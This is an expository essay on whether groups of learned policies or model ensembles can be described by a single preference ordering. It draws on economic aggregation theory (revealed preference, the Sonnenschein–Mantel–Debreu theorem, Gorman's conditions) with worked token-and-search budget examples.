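# Does a population of learned policies or an ensemble of models have one coherent preference ordering?

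## What would it mean for many policies to have one preference ordering?

A preference ordering is a ranking of options from best to worst, with ties allowed. Economists and decision theorists use it as a compact description of a chooser, because anyone who knows the ordering and the available options can predict the choice. The chooser in this theory is usually one person or one firm, but many trained AI systems are compound choosers. A single network may contain several distinguishable ways of acting, and engineers often run several networks together and treat their joint output as the system's decision. Economists have long studied whether one ordering can describe a compound chooser, such as a nation of consumers or an electorate, and most of the relevant results come from that work.

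### Policies, populations and ensembles

A policy is a rule for acting. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) defines it as a function, π: S → Δ(A), that takes a state and returns the probability of each possible action. A more general policy takes the whole history as its input. A learned policy is one produced by training, such as a chatbot. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the state, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action.

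A sub-policy is a part of a policy that can itself steer behaviour, usually towards a narrower goal. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained a network to predict the movements of a simulated four-legged robot that walks to coloured spots in a set order. They then added small controllers that adjust the network's internal activity about halfway through its layers. Each controller made the robot head for one spot, and switching them on in the right sequence solved longer routes than any in the training data. Tan and colleagues divided a network by layer, reading a separate next-token distribution from each. It is less clear that a layer makes choices in any useful sense, so the number of sub-policies depends partly on what the observer counts as one.

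A population is a collection of policies that each act for themselves. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained racing drones against a population made up of saved earlier versions of the same policy and a fixed pool of policies from other training methods. An ensemble instead produces one joint output. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version for language models, in which several models read the same text and a program averages their probabilities for the next token, then draws the token from that average. Other ensembles combine finished answers, according to the survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025).

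Below, a "member" is any one of the things being combined, the "group" is all the members treated as one chooser, and the "aggregation rule" is the procedure that turns the members' choices, rankings, utilities or probabilities into the group's.

### Orderings and utility functions

A preference ordering must be complete and transitive. Completeness requires that for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. *Rationality*, an online introduction to how economists use that word, points out that neither condition limits what the chooser cares about. For example, a policy that ranked every harmful action above every helpful one could satisfy both.

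A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for more preferred options. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. One such function scores each option by the number of options it is at least as good as. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* treat the existence result as first-year material.

Only the order of those scores matters. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C describe the same ordering as 100, 2 and 1, and economists call such a function ordinal. In a cardinal utility function, the relative sizes of the gaps between scores matter too, and choices among gambles can reveal them. For example, a chooser who is indifferent between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C values B halfway between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this method to Frank Ramsey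 in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The zero and unit of a cardinal function are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales, which makes it a problem to add the utilities of different members.

When options vary continuously, as amounts of money or compute do, completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee that a utility function exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* give the classic exception, lexicographic preferences, in which more of good 1 is always better and good 2 only breaks ties. A utility function would need a separate, non-overlapping interval of numbers for every possible amount of good 1. Each interval would contain a different fraction, but there are more real amounts than fractions, so no such function exists. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that complete and transitive preferences over ordinary bundles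 of goods do have a utility function if they are also continuous, meaning that if x is strictly better than y, anything close enough to x is still better than anything close enough to y.

Preferences can also be incomplete. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on when it makes sense to model a system as maximising utility, describes a chooser that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. An indifferent chooser would make either trade for a small bonus, but one with incomplete preferences may still refuse, and no utility function over toppings can reproduce that behaviour.

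All of this assumes that someone knows the preferences. In practice, researchers mostly observe choices and infer preferences from them, which are called revealed preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces how machine learning adopted this practice. The field's most common model of choice allows for error by making the probability of option c proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility. At β = 0 choice is random, and as β grows the option with the highest expected utility is chosen almost every time. Economists long disagreed about whether the inferred preferences are real mental evaluations or just a summary of behaviour. For a group of policies, the only safe starting point is to treat them as a summary of behaviour.

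### Fit, stability and interpretability

The claim that a group "has a utility function" may mean that some preference ordering fits the group's choices, that the same ordering still fits when circumstances change, or that the ordering gives true information about the group's members. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

Whether one ordering fits a set of choices can be tested exactly when the options are finite and the choices from every possible menu are known. *Choice, Preferences and Utility* states that such an ordering exists if and only if two conditions hold. First, an option chosen from a large menu must also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. Second, if two options are both chosen from a small menu, any larger menu that contains the small one must have both among its choices or neither. Real data never cover every menu, and with few observations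 an ordering is easy to fit. The fit can even be uninformative, because any behaviour maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same score, as Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) note in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They therefore reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for something whose behaviour differs between at least two circumstances.

Stability is a stricter requirement. Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as one agent only if the single-agent model still predicts correctly after someone intervenes on the parts. They tested this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country sets its pollution level by a vote. They shifted the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and trained a neural network to translate each shift into new parameters for one utility function per country. Compared with assuming no change, these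 functions cut the prediction error by 88.6% under median voting and by 95.0% under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the harm their votes do to others. When a randomly drawn citizen decided for each country, the single-agent model did 9.3% worse than assuming no change.

Some of that last failure is noise, since a fixed prediction can't match the varying results of a lottery. The test is also more lenient than it looks. Each country's utility function had the same quadratic form as its citizens' and could change when the citizens did. Only the parameter for how a country reacts to world pollution had to stay fixed. That seems the right standard for models too. If an engineer retrains a member, the group's ordering may reasonably change, but a new menu or a new price should not change it.

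A group's behaviour can also depend on which policies are in it. Geles and colleagues trained four drone policies together, and they settled into complementary racing lines and almost never collided. When each policy raced against copies of itself, the share of the race completed fell to about 60%.

Interpretability can fail even where fit and stability hold. An actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, combines a critic trained only to predict accurately the reward each action will bring with a learned actor that picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither part has the true reward as its objective, yet Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a one-step version, that the pair acts as a single agent whose utility is the true reward. That utility function describes neither the actor nor the critic. The problem also exists for single choosers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues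 cite work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that behaviour, even with a bias towards simple explanations, cannot rule out a chooser that satisfies its own preferences as little as possible. The Pareto condition, under which a group prefers x to y whenever every member does, is a minimal link between the group's ordering and its members.

### Ways to combine members

The literature studies five main aggregation rules:

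- Adding up what each member takes from a shared budget. Every member picks its own bundle, and the group's choice is the total. If a single imaginary chooser would always pick that total, economists call it a representative agent.
- Voting on a common action. Members submit rankings or favourites and one action results for everybody, though majority votes over three or more options can run in a circle.
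- Adding utilities. Each option's score is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and the highest score wins.
- Averaging output probabilities. A linear pool takes the weighted average, P(o) = Σ βᵢPᵢ(o). A logarithmic pool takes the weighted product and rescales it to sum to one, P(o) ∝ Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat the logarithm of a member's probability as its utility, which makes the logarithmic pool a weighted sum of utilities in another form.
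- Bargaining or vetoing. A move away from the current state needs every member's consent, possibly after the members have struck side deals.

These rules can disagree completely about the same members. Take three policies and three joint actions, with these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Policy 3 | 0 | 8 | 10 |

A majority prefers A to each alternative. Adding the policies' utilities ranks B first, with a total of 12 against 10 for C and 6 for A. If each policy puts all its probability on its favourite, an equal-weight linear pool picks A two thirds of the time, C one third of the time, and B never. If each policy has a veto, the group stays with whichever option it starts with, because at least one policy objects to every move. This is the same pattern as in the pizza example, even though each of the three policies has complete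 preferences.

The rules differ because they use different information. A vote needs only ordinal rankings, while the sum needs cardinal utilities on a common scale. Dividing Policy 3's utilities by ten changes none of its own choices, but it makes A the winner under the sum. The linear pool gives the group a lottery. Fu and colleagues prove that sampling from the pool is equivalent to picking one model at random for each token and sampling the token from that model, so the ensemble works like the random citizen in the pollution simulation. The ensemble may then be best described by a random utility model, in which each choice follows a ranking drawn from a fixed mixture of consistent rankings.

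Even within one family of methods, the result can depend on whether probabilities are combined over whole completions or token by token. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined GPT-2's continuations of "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" by multiplying probabilities, which favours names that are plausible under both prompts. With the same members and formula, multiplying the probabilities of whole completions gave scores that correlated at 0.958 with those from a prompt asking for someone who is both, while multiplying token by token gave a correlation of 0.090, partly because it favoured bland openings that suit either prompt, such as "a great guy".

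### From consumers to policies

The theory of totals deals with consumers who have budgets and face prices. For policies, the goods are things like tokens, processor time and tool calls, each with a price per unit, and the budget is a member's allowance. A member's demand function gives how much of each good it takes at any given prices and allowance. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats tokens as a kind of currency, because providers bill by the token. Tokens are also more than one good. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) points out that input tokens use up memory, while output tokens take time because the model has to produce them in sequence.

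Suppose a thousand tokens cost 1 credit, a web search costs 4, and two agents have 40 credits each. The coding agent buys 32,000 tokens and 2 searches, and the research agent buys 8,000 tokens and 8 searches. Together they buy 40,000 tokens and 10 searches for 80 credits. The question is whether a single chooser with 80 credits would buy the same bundle, and would keep matching the group's total as prices change. If the agents instead start with allocations they can trade, we add up their excess demands, meaning what each agent wants at current prices minus what it already holds.

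The translation fails when no member faces a price. In *RCR-Router* (2025), a learned allocator limits each agent to 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens of the team's shared memory. The allocator's training reward is the quality of the result minus a penalty for tokens and delay. The penalty acts as a price, but only the allocator responds to it. How the agents use their quotas doesn't show what they would give up for more memory, so any preference ordering found in their behavior is probably the allocator's. A similar problem arises with a policy trained without prices, which may take the same amounts at any price until its allowance runs out.

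Prices also don't help with a joint action. An ensemble can divide an allowance of a thousand tokens among its members, but it can't divide the next token, so the theory of voting or pooling applies instead. Shared results fall between these cases. If one agent's search also answers another's question, the second agent's demand depends on what the first one took, so their separate demand functions can't simply be added up. Full markets, in which agents' bids would set the prices, are still mostly a proposal, and He and colleagues list dynamic token markets among directions for future research. For now the clearest application is a group like the coding and research agents, with separate allowances, posted prices and at least two things to buy.

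## If every member is consistent, must their total be consistent?

The total need not be consistent even if every member is, as an example with two agents and two goods shows. Suppose sub-policies A and B each have their own 10 credits to spend on blocks of a thousand tokens and web searches at posted prices. On Monday a block costs 2 credits and a search costs 1. On Tuesday a block costs 1 and a search costs 2. The table lists purchases as (blocks, searches).

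| | Credits | Monday's purchase | Tuesday's purchase | Tuesday's purchase at Monday's prices | Monday's purchase at Tuesday's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | (4, 2) | (4, 3) | 11 | 8 |
| Policy B | 10 | (3, 4) | (2, 4) | 8 | 11 |
| Total | 20 | (7, 6) | (6, 7) | 19 | 19 |

Economists check such records with the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that a buyer who chooses x when y is affordable never choose y when x is affordable. Policy A passes. On Tuesday it could have repeated its Monday purchase for 8 credits but bought a different bundle, so it seems to prefer the Tuesday bundle, which it couldn't afford on Monday at 11 credits. Policy B passes for the same reason with the days reversed. The group fails because on Monday it spent 20 credits on (7, 6) when (6, 7) would have cost 19, and on Tuesday it spent 20 on (6, 7) when (7, 6) would have cost 19.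 No single ordering that favours having more of both goods can produce both purchases.

Each member's record, however, fits an ordinary utility function. By Afriat's theorem, if a finite record of prices and purchases contains no contradictions of this kind, some continuous utility function that rises with the amount of each good fits it (Brown 1997, *Three Lectures on the Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies*).

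The contradiction arises because the price change raises A's purchasing power and lowers B's. On Tuesday, A's Monday bundle costs 8 credits, so A has 2 left over and buys another search. B's Monday bundle costs 11, so B has to save a credit and gives up a block of tokens. The group ends up with fewer blocks, though they became cheaper, and more searches, though they became more expensive. If B had instead given up half a search, Tuesday's total would have been (7, 6.5). That costs 20.5 at Monday's prices, so the contradiction would have disappeared. The economist W. M. Gorman's conditions for a representative agent build on this point by requiring all members to spend an extra credit in the same way.

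So a group can fail the test even when every member is consistent. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, makes a similar criticism of models of national economies. Anyone who tests a model with one representative consumer is testing both the theory of behaviour and the assumption that one consumer can represent everybody.

### The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem

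An individual's demand has regularities besides the weak axiom, and the group's total demand might share some of them. In the early 1970s the economist Hugo Sonnenschein conjectured that hardly any still hold when demands are added up, and Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved him right in 1974.

Their theorem concerns excess demand, so the members start with goods instead of credits. The example still works if A and B each start with 3⅓ blocks and 3⅓ searches. These holdings are worth 10 credits on both days, so both policies can afford the same purchases as before. The group's excess demand is its purchases minus its holdings of 6⅔ of each good, which comes to (⅓, −⅔) on Monday and (−⅔, ⅓) on Tuesday. The group would therefore buy blocks when they cost twice as much as searches and sell them when they cost half as much.

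Write Z(p) for the group's total excess demand at the price list p. Three properties of individual excess demand always carry over to it:

- Continuity. Z(p) doesn't jump: small enough changes in prices cause only small changes in quantities.
- Homogeneity of degree zero. Z(λp) = Z(p) for any positive number λ. Only relative prices count, because doubling every price also doubles the value of what the members hold.
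- Walras's law. p · Z(p) = 0. At current prices, the goods the group wants to buy are worth exactly as much as the goods it wants to sell. On Monday, for example, 2 × ⅓ − 1 × ⅔ = 0.

These three properties are the only ones that carry over from the members to the total. Debreu's result, as Kirman states it, is that for any function f with these properties and any positive number ε, there is a finite group of members whose total excess demand equals f at every price list in which all prices are above ε. Each member starts with some of every good and has textbook preferences, meaning that it prefers more to less and prefers a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one.

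An individual's demand has far more structure than this. Besides the weak axiom, it obeys the Slutsky conditions, which concern how demand responds to a price change once the chooser is compensated for lost purchasing power. One requires the effect of the token price on searches to equal the effect of the search price on tokens. Total demand need not satisfy the weak axiom or any of the Slutsky conditions. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, Debreu (1983) concluded that utility maximisation puts "essentially no restriction" on total excess demand.

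The theorem needs ε because total demand keeps some structure when a price is near zero. Members who always want more will ask for enormous amounts of a good that is almost free, so their total demand can't take an arbitrary form there. The economist Yves Balasko objected in 1986 that this restriction makes the class of possible totals much smaller than the theorem suggests. Kirman thought the objection made no material difference to the main point. He seems right about compute, at least while the provider charges well above zero for every resource.

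The loss of structure matters if prices are supposed to settle by themselves. A single textbook consumer has one stable equilibrium, a set of relative prices at which its excess demand is zero. Now suppose A and B have continuous demand and ask for very large amounts of any good that is nearly free. The group then wants to buy blocks when they are nearly free, sell them at half the price of a search, buy them at twice the price of a search, and sell them when they are very expensive, so its excess demand for blocks must cross zero at least three times. If a price-setter raises the price of whatever is in short supply, prices will move away from an equilibrium somewhere between the Monday and Tuesday prices. Chiappori and Ekeland (2011) point out in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics* that one can always construct a group with a single equilibrium, within a given range of prices, that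 this procedure never settles on. Developers who want agents to bid for compute therefore can't assume that the market will have a single, stable equilibrium just because each agent is consistent.

### Why the total can take any shape

The original proofs are technical, but Chiappori and Ekeland found a simpler one in *Individual Excess Demands*. A member with only its holdings to spend can afford a trade when the goods it gets are worth no more than the goods it gives up. Doubling or halving the trade doesn't change whether the member can afford it. So if a member's trades are consistent, they stay consistent when the trade at each price list is multiplied by a different positive number, because this doesn't change which of its other trades the member could have made instead.

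Policies A and B show how widely the group's total can vary while each member stays consistent. A buys ⅔ of a block on both days, and B sells ⅓ of a block on Monday and 1⅓ on Tuesday. Since A always buys, it is better off when blocks are cheap, however many it buys, while B always sells and is better off when they are expensive. To make the group buy 5 blocks on Monday and sell 5 on Tuesday, A can buy 6 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday while B sells 1 and then 6, with larger holdings to cover the trades. Both members are still consistent because A still only buys and B still only sells. The same method works for any other pair of numbers, and for any continuous pattern across a range of prices.

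With more goods, each member's trade is an arrow with several components. Walras's law requires the arrow to have zero value at current prices, which removes one dimension, so with three goods the possible arrows lie in a plane. Three members' arrows, pointing 120 degrees apart, can sum to any point in that plane if each can have any positive length. If a sum requires a zero or negative length, adding a large enough equal amount to all three lengths makes them positive without changing the sum, because three equal arrows at those angles cancel out. Two members could reach only the wedge between their arrows. In general, M goods leave M − 1 dimensions, and it takes M arrows to cover them with positive lengths. Mantel's 1974 proof, for smooth functions, needed 2M members. Debreu's proof needed only M and covered every continuous function.

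The directions can't be arbitrary, because each member's arrows at different prices must fit together. Chiappori and Ekeland ensure this by starting from the member's indirect utility V(p), which is the highest utility it can reach at prices p. Its excess demand can then be written as

z(p) = −∇V(p) / μ(p),

where ∇V(p) collects the effects on V of raising each price a little and μ(p) is a positive number. The member buys the goods whose price rises hurt it and sells those whose price rises help it. V fixes the direction of trade and μ fixes the amount, and apart from smoothness and the requirement that only relative prices matter, μ can be anything positive. One can even choose the M functions V before knowing which total they are supposed to produce. Only the amounts have to fit the target.

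### Similar members don't solve the problem

In Debreu's construction, as Kirman notes, each member has one particular good that it wants to buy more of at all prices. The theorem may depend on such strange tastes, and the total might be consistent if the members' tastes were more reasonable or more similar.

The total may be inconsistent even if every member has homothetic preferences. Preferences are homothetic if the mix of goods a member wants depends on prices but not on its wealth, so that doubling its budget doubles its purchase of everything. This severe restriction rules out, for example, a policy that spends its first credits on tokens and only later ones on searches. Yet Mantel (1976), in *Homothetic preferences and community excess demand functions*, proved that groups with homothetic preferences can generate the same arbitrary totals.

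Similar tastes don't guarantee a consistent total either. *Market Excess Demand in Exchange Economies with Identical Preferences and Collinear Endowments* (Kirman and Koch, 1986) covers the case where all members have exactly the same preferences and hold goods in the same proportions. Each member's holdings are then a scaled copy of every other's, so a change in relative prices doesn't affect their relative wealth. Even if the distribution of wealth is fixed in advance and almost equal, the total can still match any function with the three properties, except at prices very close to zero. Wealth can't be exactly equal, because then the members would be identical and the total would just be a multiple of what one of them wants.

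This version is the most relevant to AI systems, since many groups of agents consist of copies of one model. Suppose an engineer runs ten copies with the same instructions but different allowances. Their preferences may be almost identical, but a copy with a large allowance may spend an extra credit differently from a copy with a small one. This kind of difference made the total for A and B inconsistent, and it can arise even when tastes are the same. Kirman and Koch's result rules out the argument that a group must be consistent because its members are all the same model. It doesn't imply that ten copies of an actual model will be inconsistent, because the preferences in the proof were constructed to produce the result.

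Brown connects these results using an older theorem by Edmund Eisenberg. Under that theorem, a group has a representative agent if all members have homothetic preferences and their shares of total income don't depend on prices. Mantel kept the first condition and dropped the second, and Kirman and Koch did the reverse. In both cases, only the three properties still held.

Nearly identical preferences also don't guarantee that the total behaves like a single consumer. Members with identical homothetic preferences have a representative agent and a single equilibrium, even if their holdings differ. But Gjerstad (1996), in *Multiple Equilibria in Exchange Economies with Homothetic, Nearly Identical Preferences*, shows that when the preferences are only nearly identical, there can be several equilibria, which a single textbook consumer never has.

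### Fixed budgets are a harder case

Most agents today, like A and B in the original example, get an allowance of credits that stays the same when prices change, and they don't trade holdings. Economists call the total in this case market demand. Sonnenschein asked about market demand too, but that question took much longer to solve.

The scaling trick no longer works. Doubling a trade worth nothing on balance leaves it worth nothing, but doubling a bundle that costs 10 credits raises its cost to 20, and the member has only 10. Chiappori and Ekeland settled the question in 1997 with the Cartan–Kähler theorem, a result about systems of partial differential equations. They found that the total can again be almost anything if there are at least as many members as goods, but they proved less than Mantel and Debreu had. Their result requires the total to be an analytic function, meaning one that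 a power series reproduces near every point. It is also local, guaranteeing a group that produces the desired total only in some neighbourhood of a given price list, and that neighbourhood may be very small.

This gap may not matter much to a developer with a log of past purchases. A log is a finite set of observations, and *Testable implications of general equilibrium theory* (Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues, 2002) points out that Jordi Andreu had already solved that case in 1982, with the same negative answer. Showing that fixed budgets can break the weak axiom doesn't require such a theorem, because A and B did so with 10 credits each.

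### Small groups keep some structure

All of these results need enough members. With fewer members than goods, there are too few arrows to cover every direction, so some totals are impossible. Erwin Diewert in 1977, and John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis in 1980, found extra conditions that the total excess demand of such a small group must satisfy. According to Chiappori and Ekeland, neither paper shows that these conditions are sufficient. Later work on households turned the idea into a test of a matrix's rank, which can set a lower limit on the number of decision-makers.

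Whether a group of policies counts as small depends on how finely goods are defined. If the only goods are tokens, searches and processor time, three agents are enough for the theorem. But Debreu (1975), in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, defines goods much more finely, by date, place and possibly an event on which delivery depends. Processor time at noon and processor time at midnight would then be two goods, and two agents planning a day's use would face dozens. Their total would keep some structure, but usually less than a single chooser's.

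### What individual records can restore

Many economists took the theorem to mean that utility maximisation has no testable consequences for a market as a whole. The best-known reply is Brown and Matzkin (1996), *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*. They assume that an observer knows the prices, each member's income and the total amount of each good, but not who consumed what. Such data from a few occasions with different prices and incomes can be enough to prove that not every member was maximising utility.

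In the opening example, two consistent members with 10 credits each could produce the totals (7, 6) and (6, 7). But if A had 19 credits on both days and B had 1, B could have bought at most half a block or one search on Monday, and one block or half a search on Tuesday. However the totals are divided between them, A's Tuesday bundle would have cost at most 18.5 credits on Monday, and its Monday bundle at most 18.5 on Tuesday, less than the 19 it had each day. A has therefore broken the weak axiom, and the observer can tell this without seeing any of A's purchases.

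For the general case, Brown and Matzkin write down inequalities that must hold if every member maximises a utility function, stays within its budget and consumes part of the observed total. Some of the quantities, such as each member's purchases and utility levels, are unknown. The Tarski–Seidenberg algorithm, a procedure from mathematical logic, can eliminate these unknowns and leave conditions on the data alone. For example, the equation ax² + bx + c = 0, with a not zero, has a real solution for x exactly when b² − 4ac ≥ 0, a condition that doesn't contain x. Brown and Matzkin showed that the conditions on the data can fail, which makes the theory testable, by giving an example of two observations that no group of utility maximisers could have produced.

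The method is limited in practice because, as Brown explains, the algorithm can take doubly exponential time in the worst case. He and Matzkin worked out a usable condition for pairs of observations, but with three or more observations, the data can satisfy it for every pair and still be inconsistent with the theory.

Using a different method, Chiappori and colleagues showed that an observer who can see how equilibrium prices respond to changes in each member's holdings can usually recover the members' preferences, as well as test whether they have any. The exceptions include homothetic preferences. But if the observer sees only the group's total holdings, and there are at least as many members as goods, the restrictions disappear again. Any sufficiently smooth relation between totals and prices then fits some group of utility maximisers, at least locally, given a suitable hidden rule for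 dividing the goods.

Developers are better placed than most economists to apply the weak axiom to each agent, because their logs can record every agent's allowance and purchases. An outsider who sees only a company's total use of compute has much less evidence. A good result doesn't establish in either case that the group has one preference ordering. Brown specifies that his hypothesis is about splitting a total into consistent individual demands, not about the total behaving like one individual. A and B would pass Brown and Matzkin's test even though their total is inconsistent.

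### Possible doesn't mean typical

The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem establishes that for every total with the three properties, some group produces it. It does not establish how likely a group of actual consumers or policies is to produce a bizarre total, and the existence of a group that does is only weak evidence about the groups one is likely to encounter.

There is some evidence that a total can be more regular than its members. Werner Hildenbrand showed that a suitable spread of incomes can make total demand more regular than the individual demands. *Alan Kirman* (Casella, Thoron and Trannoy, 2007) describes a real case from the wholesale fish market in Marseille. Individual buyers there didn't generally buy less when the price went up, but the market as a whole did. Kirman, who is otherwise very critical of representative agents, regarded it as an open question how far differences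 between members can make the total regular.

The question is harder for policies that a developer has trained together on a joint reward. Such a group is not a random draw from all possible groups, because training may have rewarded its members for dividing resources sensibly. Their total might then be quite consistent at the prices and allowances that occurred in training. The theorem is a reason not to assume the same at other prices, but only measurements can show how consistent a given group is.

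### Do learned policies satisfy the assumptions?

Debreu assumes that each member's demand is a continuous function of prices and wealth. Learned policies may violate this assumption in two ways. Many sample their actions, so the same prices can lead to different purchases, and demand would have to be defined as the average purchase. A policy may also switch abruptly from one plan to another. For example, a language model that reads prices as text might treat 1.99 and 2.00 quite differently. These jumps matter less in a large and varied group. Economists have known since Antoine Augustin Cournot in the nineteenth century that individual jumps can largely disappear in the total if they occur at different prices. Copies of one model may all jump at the same price, so their total could jump too.

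Debreu also assumes that only relative prices matter. If a developer doubles every price and allowance, the agents can afford exactly what they could before and should buy the same things. A policy that has learned to be careful with large numbers may buy differently. The developer can easily check this by restating all prices and allowances in half-credits. If the purchases change, a utility function over tokens and searches can't describe the policy, since its options are the same.

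The assumption that members spend their whole budget is probably the least realistic. It holds for a consumer who always wants more of something, but an agent may finish its task with a third of its credits left. If it can save them for later, we can count saved credits as another good, so the budget is still fully spent. If unused credits expire, the agent leaves them because it wants nothing more. Walras's law then fails, and so does some of the reasoning behind the weak axiom, because buying x when a cheaper y was available no longer shows that the agent prefers x to y.

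The theory also requires each member to care only about its own bundle, so it doesn't cover agents that use each other's results. Agents working on separate tasks come much closer to meeting this condition.

The last assumption is that every member maximises a utility function subject to its budget. Some learned policies surely don't, but this is no reason to expect a more orderly total. Dropping the assumption allows more kinds of policies without excluding utility maximisers, so every total that A and B can produce is still possible.

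## What must the members share for their total to act like one chooser?

The total for policies A and B was inconsistent because a price change left A with spare credits and B short of them, and the two adjusted in different ways. If both had used an extra credit in the same way, the total would not have depended on which of them had it. Giovanni Battista Antonelli published this condition in 1886, and W. M. Gorman developed it in papers of 1953 and 1961.

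### Where an extra credit goes

Write xᵢ(p, yᵢ) for the bundle that member i buys at prices p with a budget of yᵢ, and suppose the group's total depends only on prices and the total budget. Moving a credit from member j to member i doesn't change the total budget, so it can't change the total purchase either. Whatever i buys with the extra credit has to be exactly what j gives up:

∂xᵢ/∂yᵢ = ∂xⱼ/∂yⱼ

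At given prices, the left side can vary only with i's budget and the right side only with j's. They can be equal for every pair of budgets only if neither varies at all. So every member buys the same list of quantities b(p) with its next credit, however many credits it already has, and every demand function has the form

xᵢ(p, yᵢ) = aᵢ(p) + b(p)yᵢ.

Members may differ in aᵢ(p) but must share the slope b(p). On a graph of purchases against budget, their lines are straight and parallel.

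We still need to show that some utility function produces the total. Oyama (2025), in *Aggregate Demand*, starts with members whose indirect utility, the highest utility they can reach at prices p with budget yᵢ, is Vᵢ = Aᵢ(p) + B(p)yᵢ. Roy's identity gives demand for a good as minus the effect of its price on V, divided by the effect of the budget on V. Each member's demand is therefore −(∂Aᵢ/∂p + yᵢ·∂B/∂p)/B, a straight line in yᵢ with the same slope for everyone. Adding up these demands gives the demand of a single chooser with indirect utility ΣAᵢ(p) + B(p)Y, where Y is the total budget.

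The members' tastes can still differ. Suppose a block of tokens costs 2 credits and a search costs 1. Agent C always starts by buying 3 blocks, agent D always starts by buying 4 searches, and each then spends half of what is left on blocks and half on searches. With 20 credits each, C buys 6.5 blocks and 7 searches, and D buys 4 blocks and 12 searches. If we move 10 credits from D to C, C buys 9 blocks and 12 searches, and D buys 1.5 blocks and 7 searches. The total is 10.5 blocks and 19 searches both times. A single agent with 40 credits would buy the same total if it started by buying 3 blocks and 4 searches, then split the rest evenly. The totals no longer match once D has fewer than 4 credits and can't afford its first purchase.

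Economists mostly use two special cases:

- Identical homothetic preferences. All members want the same mix of goods at given prices, whatever their budgets, so aᵢ(p) is zero and only the size of the purchase differs. Members with different homothetic preferences don't qualify, because their next credits go to different mixes.
- Quasi-linear preferences. Utility is x₁ + φᵢ(x₂, x₃, …), so another unit of good 1 is always worth the same, while the other goods can become less valuable as the member gets more of them. Each member buys the other goods up to the point where they stop being worth their price in good 1, and puts everything left over into good 1.

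The quasi-linear case seems more promising for agents. If good 1 is saved credits, this case describes an agent that buys the tokens and searches its task justifies and saves the rest. Such agents can have completely different tasks and still meet the condition, provided each saved credit is worth as much to an agent as the one before and every agent has some left to save. An agent on a tight allowance will spend an extra credit on its task, so the total will depend on which agent gets the credit.

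Only identical homothetic preferences meet the condition for every possible split of credits, including splits that leave a member with none. This is because a member without credits buys nothing, so aᵢ(p) must be zero.

Real consumers don't come close to meeting it. In *Gorman revisited*, Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2013) tested the condition on 342 Spanish households, using five observations of each household's spending on 15 kinds of goods. For a single household, the test looks for a utility level u and a value β of an extra euro at each date such that

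uₛ ≤ uₜ + βₜ pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ)

for every pair of dates s and t, where q is the household's purchase. Such numbers existed for 326 of the households. Gorman's condition also requires βₜ to be the same for all households at each date, and no such values existed for the 326. Sorting the households by age, schooling, size and number of children didn't help: every subgroup with more than one household failed. The smallest number of groups that would all pass lay somewhere between 90 and 103.

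The failure means only that total spending depends on who has the money. The households' actual total may still have been consistent over those five observations. A developer could run the same test on a log of agents' purchases. I expect agents with similar job descriptions to fail it about as easily as households with similar demographics.

One can give up the straight lines and still describe the group with a single number. Chiappori and Ekeland discuss a case where the fraction of the budget that a member spends on each good is c(p) + d(p)·ln y, with the same c and d for everyone. The group then divides its spending as one member would with a budget of ỹ, where

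ln ỹ = Σ yᵢ ln yᵢ / Σ yᵢ.

If two copies of a model have 50 credits each, they divide their combined spending as one copy with 50 credits would. If one has 90 credits and the other has 10, they divide it as one copy with about 72 credits would. This comparison to a single copy could be useful when copies of one model have unequal allowances, but members with different preferences need another approach.

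### Fixed shares of the budget

Gorman wanted one ordering that works however the members split the budget. A developer who fixes the agents' allowances needs an ordering that works only for that split. Eisenberg (1958), in *Aggregation of Utility Functions*, proved that a group has a utility function if each member has a fixed budget and a concave, continuous utility function that doubles when the bundle doubles. These members all have homothetic preferences, but their tastes can differ by any amount.

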